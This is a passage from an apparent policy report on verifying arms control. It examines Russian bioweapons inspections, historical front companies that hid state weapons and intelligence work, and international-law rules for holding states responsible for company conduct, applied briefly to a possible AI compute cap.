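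In August 1992, after a defector gave them more information, Britain and the United States protested about continuing work at Pasechnik's old institute. They then negotiated a joint statement with Russia, issued on September 14 and usually called the Trilateral Agreement. In it, Russia said it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed test facilities, and dissolved the Defense Ministry department that ran the program. It also agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets.

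The first exercise was a four-day Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute that November, with American and British observers. According to Kelly, the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics on the commission watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, and the observers thought the inquiry superficial.

American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, then Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. They were supposed to give 24 hours' notice, though travel sometimes made it longer. Defining a site caused more trouble, because Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see. Russia insisted on the legal boundary of the named institution, so the visitors could enter another organization's building only if they gave up one of their four visits. A government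 could therefore keep inspectors out of part of a complex, without openly refusing them, by dividing it among several legal entities.

Despite this, the teams found large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, and space for weapons-filling lines at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. Containment was also stricter than the current work required. Kelly considered this evidence of weapons activity since 1975.

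### The return visits to private companies

Russia used its return visits in February and March 1994 partly to inspect private companies. In the United States, it chose two Pfizer sites, at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, and a government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. In Britain, it chose Evans Medical in Liverpool.

Vigo had been a wartime plant for growing anthrax and filling weapons. The equipment was still there, but it plainly dated from the 1940s and had fallen into disrepair. Russia believed Evans Medical made anthrax, but the company had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the 1990–91 Gulf War. With help from government advisers, Evans gave the visitors the access they asked for and, in Kelly's view, showed that it had never done prohibited work. Kelly worked for the British Ministry of Defence, so his opinion deserves some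 caution. But the accusation was specific, and visitors could check the company's simple explanation against the site.

The Russian visits to American sites did serious political damage. Pfizer feared losing commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits had probably not harmed the company's interests, but its reaction spread through the drug industry. He counts the hostility of Pfizer and the industry's trade association among the reasons the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. A government that wants to inspect another country's firms will probably have to let its own be inspected, and those firms may be able to block the arrangement.

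### How the process collapsed

In April 1994 the three governments met in London to discuss their past programs and access to military sites. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former weapons work, but Russia did not reciprocate. It made a presentation in Moscow that October, which the other two found badly incomplete. Draft rules for future visits would have limited each visit to two days and required all sides to agree on its objectives.

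No more visits followed. The last communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered. Kelly attributes much of the failure to Russia's incomplete account and its refusal to open military sites, but also says the Western governments lost interest because they had other business with Russia that was easier to settle.

Gorbachev and Yeltsin may not have been able to ensure full disclosure. NTI reports that as Western pressure grew, military leaders with an interest in the program shielded it from scrutiny within their own government. Many of them later took charge of Russia's biological defense program and of the commission overseeing disarmament. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the obstruction was presidential policy and how much was officials protecting themselves. Inspectors could not settle this, because laboratory visits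 could not show what a president had ordered his generals to do.

### Capacity, purpose and command

The inspectors could see what the institutes were able to do, but they depended mainly on insiders to learn what the work was for and who had ordered it. Kelly writes that, without full disclosure from the hosts, inspectors had to check each explanation against intelligence, and that knowledgeable defectors were crucial to reaching definite conclusions. He saw a similar pattern in Iraq, where he was also an inspector. Both governments denied everything until an important defector gave a credible account, then admitted part of it.

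Physical inspection showed more than capacity. Inspectors found space for a weapons-filling line in an antibiotics factory and a chamber for explosive tests at an institute that claimed to do agricultural research. Neither had an obvious use there, which made the civilian explanations much less believable. The visits also confirmed Pasechnik's descriptions of the sites, which gave officials reason to trust him about places they could not enter. At Vigo, the age and condition of the equipment helped show that weapons work had ended long before.

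None of this was a "smoking gun", in Kelly's phrase. Western experts disagreed afterward about the size of the Russian program and whether it was active, dormant or beyond revival. Inspectors could also learn very little about command from the equipment, since a fermenter at Omutninsk would look the same whether the Defense Ministry or a civilian manager had ordered its installation. The evidence of military control came mainly from former staff.

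The inspections were weak, however, because the hosts had months to prepare for the first round and the visitors could not study documents or freely take samples. Better access might have revealed more about the sites' purpose, and purchase or budget records might have helped identify the military customer. The visits are good evidence that short, restricted inspections leave these questions open, but not that stronger inspections would.

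### The dispute today

The disagreement continued after the inspections. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that in April 2002 the US government declined to certify that Russia was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. That decision held up American money for reducing the risk from Russia's old weapons complex.

Russia has since taken back Yeltsin's admission. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials began describing the Soviet program as purely defensive and lawful. Russia says it now has no biological weapons, and it accuses others of making them. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, said that US-backed laboratories in Ukraine had tried to develop weapons components, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *New Evidence Points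 to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026). He argued that the laboratories' collections of microbes did not match the country's current health problems. This is weak evidence that they were developing weapons, because public health laboratories also study diseases that are not currently spreading. Ukraine has denied the charge. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about such violations, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation that November, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant recalled in *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*.

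The United States maintains that the Soviet program never really ended. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department assessed that the program "was absorbed, not dismantled, by the Russian Federation" and has continued to evolve. The Western Journal's *U.S. Sends Russia a Secret Warning Regarding Plague Researcher's Death* relays that passage from The Wall Street Journal. The department also concluded that Russia still has an offensive program, according to CBN's *U.S. Presses Moscow for Answers After Mysterious Death at Russian Pathogen Lab* (2026). News organizations were still citing the report in October 2026, when Washington pressed Moscow for information about the death of a technician at a Siberian plague institute.

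Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain in their 2012 history. They thought Russia might have kept parts of an offensive program, but said the situation could also be better than people feared, because outsiders did not know what had happened inside the three Defense Ministry institutes since 1992.

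## Which other governments hid such programs in companies?

Other governments hid secret work behind companies before and after Biopreparat. Germany in the 1920s, and South Africa, Iraq and Iran later in the century, used companies to conceal weapons-related work from treaty partners or inspectors. The American and West German owners of Crypto AG broke no arms treaty, and their cover lasted the longest.

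### Germany: submarine designers in The Hague

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have submarines, and the German navy feared that submarine designers would move to other work. In July 1922, three German shipyards founded a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding"). IvS was supposed to be in The Hague, but its staff worked from a shipyard in Kiel until the company settled its legal problems with the Dutch government in 1925.

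The shipyards owned IvS, and Hans Techel, who had directed U-boat design at the Kiel yard, ran its technical work. IvS kept in contact with navy headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz, according to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study based on captured German records. Accounts differ on when the navy started paying. *Reichsmarine (Navy) Rearmament*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity, says the navy subsidized the firm from 1922, but *The Inter-War Years*, an online history of the U-boats, says ministry funding began in 1925. Both could be right if the early help was informal.

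IvS did real business designing submarines for foreign navies, and a Rotterdam yard built two of them for Turkey. A boat built in Finland became the prototype for Germany's small Type II submarine. Another, built at Cádiz in Spain, was meant from the start to train German technicians. An outline for an official history of the German navy lists submarine projects for Japan, the Netherlands, Turkey, Argentina and Finland as preparation for Germany's U-boat arm. PHDN, a French history website, reproduces the outline from the record of the Nuremberg trials.

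Working through a foreign company also gave the navy a legal argument. Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928, told his interrogators that it had kept to the word of the treaty, because the submarine work took place "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland". The exchange appears in The Holocaust History Project's *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 325* (1998). Raeder agreed that the navy had tried to fulfill the letter of the treaty while avoiding it.

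Much of the money passed through Captain Walther Lohmann, a logistics officer who took charge of the navy's "black" funds in early 1923. These began with at least $25 million from the sale of scrapped warships. Lohmann chose the only auditor, who had no authority to ask whether a payment made sense. In 1925 Lohmann bought control of a bank, the Berliner Bankverein, to finance his projects. Some made military sense, such as subsidies to aircraft makers and a flying service that trained naval officers. Others were meant to refill the funds through trade, including a venture to take the British bacon market from the Danes that was bankrupt by mid-1927.

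Lohmann was exposed through his dealings with Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film company. He gave it five grants totaling more than $2.5 million, about two and a half times its capital, partly so it would make patriotic films and partly because he hoped to use its foreign offices for spying. His superiors knew about only one of them. Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, had been following the company's decline and suspected official support. A former director with a grudge told him about Lohmann. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on August 8 and 9, 1927.

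Wenkel had found the money but wrongly thought the navy was using it to strengthen the political right. His articles mentioned the Berliner Bankverein, and according to the CIA study, following up this detail could have exposed most of Lohmann's work. The cabinet pressured the newspaper and asked party leaders to keep quiet. A Communist deputy correctly told parliament that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. He then claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a plot against the Soviet Union, and the serious German newspapers ignored him. According to the study, the foreign press completely missed the treaty violation, and policymakers in London and Paris had probably chosen to overlook the affair.

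The scandal also came too late for the Allied inspectors, who had left Germany seven months earlier, in January 1927. Gordon (2018), in *Long Term Deception*, reports that they made more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, though many of the sites had advance warning. In their final report, the inspectors said that Germany had never intended to disarm, but they gave no conclusive proof, and the British and French governments did little about it. Some of the most important work was abroad, where the inspectors could not go. German pilots trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union, and IvS was in the Netherlands.

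Exposure seems to have made the secret program better organized. In the months after the scandal, the cabinet set up a commission to approve every clandestine project. Its members included the heads of the army and navy and the finance minister. Secret spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. IvS survived until 1945, and captured naval records then showed its purpose in detail.

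It is hard to say how far the German government was behind the program before 1927. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*, a secret navy history by Schuessler (1937), has a chapter on arming "behind the back of the Reich Government" between 1923 and the Lohmann case, according to the table of contents that PHDN reproduces. But Schuessler was an officer writing under Hitler, and he had good reason to give the navy the credit and make the earlier democratic politicians look irrelevant. The defense minister had given Lohmann a free hand, and some of Lohmann's money came from funds that parliament had voted, but Lohmann started several projects without telling even the head of the navy. Senior politicians had therefore allowed secret arming in general, but they may not have known about particular companies. The government's role was clearer under Hitler. Schuessler wrote that it took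 over the management of rearmament in 1933 and continued to conceal it from foreigners until 1935.

### South Africa: Roodeplaat and Delta G

South Africa's armed forces began a secret chemical and biological program, Project Coast, in the early 1980s. The country had been bound by the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, but the treaty that bans making chemical weapons did not open for signature until 1993. Both halves of the program had to stay secret regardless of the treaties, because one purpose was to supply poisons for use against opponents of apartheid.

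The program worked mainly through two companies near Pretoria. Delta G Scientific, set up in April 1982, handled the chemical work. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, founded in 1982 or 1983 depending on the account, did the biological work. A third company, Protechnik, followed in 1987 and tested protective equipment. Separate companies let the armed forces hire civilian scientists at competitive salaries and buy laboratory supplies without using a military name.

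The military medical service supplied the money, and Wouter Basson, an army doctor and cardiologist who also treated the prime minister, P. W. Botha, was in charge. But a Cayman Islands company that an associate had registered on Basson's behalf held 75 percent of Delta G's shares, so someone who traced them would have found an offshore investor, and perhaps a doctor, but not the South African Defence Force.

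Both companies also did ordinary work. Roodeplaat tested products for commercial customers, and its animal facilities and microbiology laboratories would have been normal for a firm in that business. Scientists later testified that they were most often told to find a poison that would make a death look natural. A toxicologist who knew only that he was measuring a compound's effects on animals could have taken the work for routine safety testing, but a request for poisoned chocolates or cigarettes made the purpose obvious. Roodeplaat kept a list of such items that it supplied in 1989.

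The companies kept their cover for about 15 years, though by the end they were privately owned. F. W. de Klerk's government wound down Project Coast in the early 1990s and let private owners, including some of the managers, take over the companies. The chemical group Sentrachem bought Delta G in 1993. In April 1994, shortly before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power, the US and British governments privately raised concerns about the program with de Klerk, so at least two foreign governments already knew a good deal about it.

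The public evidence emerged from an unrelated case in January 1997, when police arrested Basson for allegedly selling the drug ecstasy. Investigators then found trunks of Project Coast documents at an associate's home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was examining abuses under apartheid, used these documents to question scientists and officers at public hearings in 1998. The list of poisoned items was among the most damaging documents because it was written at the time and did not depend on what witnesses were willing to recall.

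The commission concluded in its October 1998 report that Basson had directed the program and that the military leadership had been grossly negligent, approving large sums for work it did not understand. The generals certainly wanted a chemical and biological program and paid for one, but it is less certain that they ordered each poison. As with Lohmann, secrecy gave one trusted officer a great deal of freedom, and his superiors could truthfully say afterward that they had not known the details.

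Basson's criminal trial began in October 1999 on charges that included murder, fraud and drug offenses. On the fraud charges, prosecutors argued that he had diverted program money into a network of companies he controlled. Basson replied that the companies belonged to foreign partners who had helped South Africa get around sanctions. The judge acquitted him on every remaining charge in April 2002. Basson did not deny that Roodeplaat and Delta G were fronts, and the acquittal does not undermine the evidence that they were. But prosecutors could not prove to a criminal standard who had owned what, even with the cooperation of a new government, access to former staff and years of forensic accounting, and investigators working from abroad would have far less evidence.

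### Iraq: animal feed at Al Hakam

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not become a party until 1991, so its legal obligations during the 1980s were weaker than South Africa's. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons. The Council created a body of inspectors, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to make sure Iraq complied.

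Al Hakam, about 60 kilometers southwest of Baghdad, was the main production plant of Iraq's biological weapons program. It was a cover organization more than a company, since Iraq's military industries built it from 1988 and it had no private owner, even on paper. Over the next two years the plant made large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. When UN inspectors first visited in September 1991, Iraqi officials said it produced single-cell protein for animal feed. They later said it also made a biological pesticide. The staff did make both products after the war, so visitors could see a working civilian process.

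The plant was in a remote place, with widely spaced buildings and heavy security, so it did not look much like a feed factory, and UNSCOM's experts were suspicious from early on. But feed, pesticide and anthrax all require fermenters, and nobody could prove from the layout what the fermenters had held before 1991. The plant was secret for about three years, and the feed story then lasted almost four more.

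UNSCOM made its breakthrough by counting growth media, the nutrient powders that bacteria feed on. Export records from suppliers showed that Iraq had imported about 39 metric tons in 1988. Officials said this was for hospitals, which use growth media to identify infections. The inspectors made the following comparison:

- Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year. At that rate, 39 tons would have lasted nearly 200 years.
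- Growth media keep for only a few years, and less once someone opens the container.
- Hospital laboratories normally buy small jars. Much of the Iraqi purchase came in drums of 25 kilograms or more.
- About 17 tons were missing. Officials said the Health Ministry had sent them to regional hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them after the war.

Together these points made the hospital story very hard to believe, though none of them proves that Iraq made anthrax. Iraq could not produce a better explanation. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that it had to assume Iraq had used the missing media for weapons. Economic sanctions depended on the commission's judgment, so Iraq had a strong reason to respond. On July 1, Iraqi officials admitted that Iraq had made biological agents, including at Al Hakam, but still denied putting any into weapons.

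Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had run Iraq's military industries, including the weapons programs. Before he could tell UNSCOM much, the government admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and led the inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm. It blamed Kamel for hiding them. This attempt to present a state program as one man's misconduct was not persuasive, because Al Hakam was a state plant working for the armed forces. The same excuse would be more plausible for a company whose private owner had fled abroad.

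Iraq admitted production before Kamel defected, but denied having weapons until afterward. Kelly's statement, quoted earlier, that Iraq denied everything until an important defector came forward is therefore true only of the weapons. In this case, material that inspectors could count and invoices kept by foreign suppliers did more than insiders to expose production. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

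### Iran: the Kalaye Electric workshop

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a safeguards agreement requires it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the terms Iran followed until 2003, it did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. But once anyone put uranium into a centrifuge to test it, Iran had to report the material.

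Kalaye Electric was nominally a watch company with a workshop in Tehran. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the state body responsible for the nuclear program, controlled the work there. Watchmaking was a reasonable cover for centrifuge development, since both need small, precise parts. But the cover was thin, because Kalaye lacked the many real products that Biopreparat had, and its secrecy probably depended mostly on nobody having a reason to look.

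Iran moved its centrifuge research to the Kalaye Electric workshop in about 1997, then to a new site at Natanz in 2002. That August the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, revealed the Natanz site, and in February 2003 it also named Kalaye Electric. The group wanted to bring down the government in Tehran, so its claims needed checking, but it gave the IAEA a name and an address.

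Iran admitted that month that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but denied having tested any machines with uranium. It let inspectors see part of the site in March and the rest in May, but refused to let them take environmental samples until August. An environmental sample is a wipe from a wall, floor or machine, which a laboratory examines for microscopic particles. When the inspectors returned to take the samples, they noticed that someone had substantially renovated the building since their earlier visits. Uranium dust is difficult to remove completely, and the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations.

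Iran was also missing 1.9 kilograms of the uranium gas it had imported in 1991. Officials said the gas had leaked from its containers, but in October 2003, after about six years of cover, they admitted that scientists had used it to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002.

The samples were excellent evidence that enriched uranium had been in the building, but they did not at first show who had made it. Some particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran might have secretly made material close to weapons grade. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA compared the particles with parts from Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

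State direction was not seriously in dispute. The admission came from the government's own nuclear organization, which could not plausibly claim that a watch company had enriched uranium on its own initiative. If Kalaye had been a real manufacturer with private shareholders, the same samples would not have shown who had asked for the tests.

### Crypto AG: a cover without a treaty

Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher-machine maker described earlier, was protecting a secret, not breaking an arms control rule. Boris Hagelin founded it in 1952 and cooperated informally with American intelligence long before he sold it. From 1970 the CIA and the BND each owned about half. They hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so no register had to name an owner.

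The two agencies made the important decisions, such as which customers would receive weakened machines. At Crypto AG, only a handful of senior people knew who owned the firm. Other employees designed, sold and repaired cipher equipment much as they would have at a competitor. Some engineers noticed that certain designs were weaker than they should have been and tried to improve them, which put the managers who knew the truth in an awkward position. A cover organization usually has to keep curious staff away from the secret work, but Crypto AG's staff handled it every day because the secret was a flaw in the product.

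The business was large and real, and its profits helped pay for other intelligence work, but the intelligence it provided was far more valuable than the profits. At the operation's peak, the machines accounted for at least 40 percent of the messages that the US National Security Agency decrypted by machine and about 90 percent of the BND's reporting on foreign diplomacy. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

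The cover nearly failed in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the company's ownership. After his release he spoke to journalists, and several former employees told them that the machines were rigged. Most of the main facts had been published by the mid-1990s. Crypto AG denied them and went on trading for more than 20 years. The agencies' own files confirmed the facts only in 2020, when the files leaked.

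Several things may explain why Crypto AG lasted so much longer than the weapons programs. It needed no large plant or dangerous materials. More importantly, no treaty gave outsiders the right to examine its books or ask who owned it. A customer who became suspicious could stop buying, and might not want to announce that its secret messages had been readable for years. Other intelligence services also had a reason to keep quiet. From 1976, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany worked together in an alliance called Maximator, which exploited the same weakened machines. The public learned about it only in 2020.

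### The cases compared

The durations below are approximate and run from the start of the cover to the first decisive public evidence. For South Africa, they include several years after the program ended.

| Case | Type of cover | Duration | First decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IvS (Germany) | Genuine design firm that the navy helped fund and direct | 23 years, 1922–1945 | Captured naval records; the 1927 scandal exposed only the funding |
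| Roodeplaat and Delta G (South Africa) | Front companies with some commercial work | 15 years, 1982–1997 | Program documents found after Basson's arrest |
| Al Hakam (Iraq) | Cover organization: a state plant making feed and pesticide | 7 years, 1988–1995 | UNSCOM's accounting of growth media |
| Kalaye Electric (Iran) | Front company under the state nuclear organization | 6 years, 1997–2003 | Environmental samples |
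| Crypto AG (United States and West Germany) | Front company with a large genuine business | 50 years, 1970–2020 | Leaked CIA and BND histories |

The two shortest-lived covers, Iraq's and Iran's, were the only ones that faced inspectors with a right to demand explanations. This is only weak evidence that inspection helps. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and inspectors arrived in Iran only after an exile group had publicly revealed where to look. Germany also had inspectors for several years, but they never reached IvS.

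### The programs nobody has found

These cases cannot show how often covers succeed, because nobody knows how many covers governments have tried. Five exposures would mean that covers nearly always fail if governments tried six, but that they nearly always hold if governments tried five hundred. Adding Biopreparat, hacking companies and the Russian mercenary firm Wagner would not help, because those came to light too.

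For the same reason, the average duration of the known cases is probably too low. The longest-lived covers are the last to appear in the record, and some that began decades ago may still be running. A researcher who compiled this table in 2019 would have had only the first four cases, whose covers lasted 13 years on average. Adding Crypto AG a year later raises the average to 20.

The way these cases came to light is also atypical. Germany and Iraq lost wars, and South Africa's government gave up power, so their successors or conquerors could open the files and question the staff. Much of what is known about Biopreparat emerged as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Only Kalaye Electric and Crypto AG came to light while the governments responsible were still in full control. These two cases are a better guide to how a compute cap might work between stable governments, but there are only two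 of them, and the evidence in each was quite different.

Luck also played a large part in exposing these programs. Lohmann might have kept his secrets much longer if he had not subsidized a failing film company, and the documents in Basson's trunks might never have surfaced without a drug investigation. Neither event had anything to do with arms control, so these cases do not show that journalists or police can usually be relied on to find such programs.

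Foreign governments may also know about a program without publicizing it. The British and French governments may have understood the Lohmann affair and said nothing. The American and British governments raised Project Coast in private three years before the public heard of it, and the members of Maximator benefited from what they knew about Crypto AG. The true rate of detection is probably higher than the public record suggests, although detection does little to enforce an agreement if governments stay silent. Sometimes the government responsible reveals the program itself. Gordon describes how Germany hid its air force for years and then, in 1935, began exaggerating its strength to frighten Britain and France.

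A list of companies that hid weapons programs also leaves out those that were wrongly suspected. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying that a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. The evidence later looked weak, and many experts concluded that the factory had only made medicines. American and British leaders went to war with Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it still had biological weapons, but investigators afterward found no stockpile. Al Hakam had fermenters, secrecy and unconvincing explanations, but nobody can say how strongly such signs point to a weapons program without knowing how often they occur at legitimate plants.

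One partial remedy is to study governments whose archives opened after they fell, because their files reveal covers that worked as well as those that failed. German naval records, for example, describe many projects that Lohmann financed. The press discovered only a few of them in 1927, mostly without understanding their purpose. This suggests that, at least in 1920s Germany, most such covers worked for as long as they were needed. But governments that collapse may be unusual in other ways, and they often burn their most sensitive papers first.

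## When is a state legally responsible for a company's acts?

A state is responsible for a company's act if the company is really part of the government, if it was using public powers at the time, or if it acted on the government's instructions or under its control. A state also becomes responsible if it adopts the act as its own afterward. If none of this applies, the state may still have broken a duty to stop the company, but that is a separate and usually less serious breach.

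### The rules on attribution

The standard rules come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a group of legal experts that the United Nations set up to develop and codify international law. The Articles are not a treaty, according to a Lexology guide for investors, and their authority comes mainly from courts. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), a judgment about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice treated Articles 4 and 8 as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed anything.

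Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. An AI company is not a party to a treaty between governments, so its training run could break domestic law without putting any state in breach of the treaty. Four articles can make a company's conduct an act of the state:

- Article 4 covers state organs. Anything a ministry, army or other government body does in that capacity is an act of the state, whatever the body's rank. Biopreparat, which the Soviet government created and ran, would clearly have counted.
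- Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A security company that runs a prison acts for the state when it disciplines prisoners, but not when it buys office furniture.
- Article 8 covers private people or groups who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

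The Commission's commentary on the Articles explains that a state does not adopt conduct under Article 11 just by expressing approval of it. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that the original attack was not an act of the Iranian state. The occupation became an act of the state when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages.

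Attribution matters even if a dispute never reaches a court. Under the Articles, a responsible state must stop the wrongful act and make full reparation for the injury. The injured state may take countermeasures by temporarily suspending some of its own obligations toward the responsible state. It must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and its response must be proportionate. A government that suspends its obligations because it wrongly blames another state for a company's act could itself be in breach of them.

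### Why ownership is not enough

International law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, even when a government owns it. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state is not responsible for a company's later conduct simply because it founded or owns the company. Otherwise, a state could breach international law because its airline hadn't paid a fuel bill, even if nobody in the government had decided to withhold payment.

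A state can be legally responsible for a company's acts if it uses its ownership to obtain a particular result. In 1989 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for taking an American company's offshore oil rights, partly through Iran's national oil company. Ownership mattered because the government had used the company to carry out its policy.

The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG, but that alone would not have made every late delivery or employment dispute at the firm an act of the United States or West Germany. Supplying the rigged machines was different, because the two agencies decided which customers would receive them. An ownership test could also have let South Africa escape responsibility for Delta G, a laboratory that its armed forces had set up and paid for, because an offshore company held most of the shares.

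### How much control is enough?

Article 8 does not define "control", and international judges have disagreed about what it requires. The main cases concern armed groups, so applying them to companies involves some guesswork.

In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, asking the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. In its 1986 judgment, the court considered two ways the United States might be responsible.

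The first test was complete dependence. If a group relies on a state so heavily that it is the state's instrument, the law can treat it as a state organ, and the state is responsible for everything the group does in that role. The court thought the evidence did not show that the contras were this dependent on the United States. The second test was effective control, which required Nicaragua to show that the United States had controlled the particular operations in which the abuses took place. American money, training, help with planning and even help in choosing targets did not prove this.

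The court still held the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, because people paid by an American agency had laid the mines on that agency's instructions. It also held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the rebels, which was its own conduct. A treaty could similarly forbid governments to help companies exceed a compute cap. An accuser would then have to prove only that the government had helped, not that it had controlled the training run.

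The overall control test comes from the 1999 appeal judgment in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried by the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. They held that a state has overall control of an organized armed group if it equips or finances the group and also helps coordinate or plan its general military activity. The test does not require proof that the state ordered a specific crime.

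The tribunal mainly argued that a state should not escape responsibility by getting others to do its work and taking care not to give them specific orders. An armed group has a chain of command, so a state that helps run the whole group can expect to influence what its members do. The argument is serious because a test that requires finding an order gives governments a reason not to put orders in writing.

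The Tadić tribunal limited its looser "overall control" test to groups with a military type of organization. For private individuals and other groups, it still required specific instructions for the act or public approval afterward. An AI company has managers and departments but is not organized like a military unit, so someone who accused a government of directing a company's training run might still have to prove specific instructions or later public approval.

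The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after capturing Srebrenica in July 1995. Yugoslavia, whose legal identity Serbia later continued, had given the Bosnian Serbs a great deal of military and financial support, including salaries for some of their officers. Officials in Belgrade also processed a promotion for the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić.

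The International Court of Justice held that these links did not make the massacre an act of Yugoslavia. The Bosnian Serb army was not a Yugoslav organ under Yugoslav law, and officers on the Yugoslav payroll still took their orders from the Bosnian Serb leadership. The army was also not completely dependent on Yugoslavia, since the two leaderships had disagreed about strategy, which suggested the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence. Bosnia had not proved that anyone in the Yugoslav government ordered the killings or controlled the operation. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), everything indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had made the decision themselves.

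Bosnia had asked the court to use the overall control test, but the judges rejected it for questions of state responsibility. They pointed out that the criminal tribunal tried individuals, so it had not needed to decide when a state is responsible. A state might also be involved enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for each crime in it. The judges' most important objection was that a state answers only for its own conduct, and the overall control test stretched the connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

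Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought effective control was a poor test when a state and an armed group share a criminal aim, according to the abstract of his opinion posted on a Canadian advocacy group's page, *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution*. If both already want the same thing, the state may never need to give an order. This could easily happen with AI, because a company's owners might want a more powerful model as much as their government does.

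The majority's concern also applies to AI. Many governments subsidize chip factories, supply cheap electricity to data centers and fund research. If such general support were enough, a state might be responsible for nearly any violation by its leading AI companies, including those it had honestly tried to prevent. The effective control test avoids this, but it lets some guilty governments escape responsibility. An accuser should also expect the ICJ to apply this test, since the court refused to relax it even for genocide. The court said that the rules of attribution do not change with the type of wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

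### How much proof is enough?

The state that makes an accusation has to prove it. In the 2007 case, Bosnia argued that it only had to show its claims were more likely true than not, while Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to attribution. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

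It is unclear which standard of proof would apply to a compute cap. A court might well want strong evidence, because accusing a major power of secretly breaking an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe would be a very grave charge. But a training run is not comparable to a massacre, and judges do not demand the same certainty in every treaty dispute. Governments can use much lower standards in their own decisions. American courts, for example, require far less evidence when they review the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

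The ICJ also gives more weight to records made at the time, testimony from people with direct knowledge, and admissions that go against a state's interests. It is wary of material that a party has prepared for the case or that comes from a single source. By these standards, Pasechnik would have been an excellent witness on the work at his Leningrad institute but a poor one on the Politburo's decisions, which he knew about only through friends.

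An accused state usually holds the best evidence. The ICJ dealt with this problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the court found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge.

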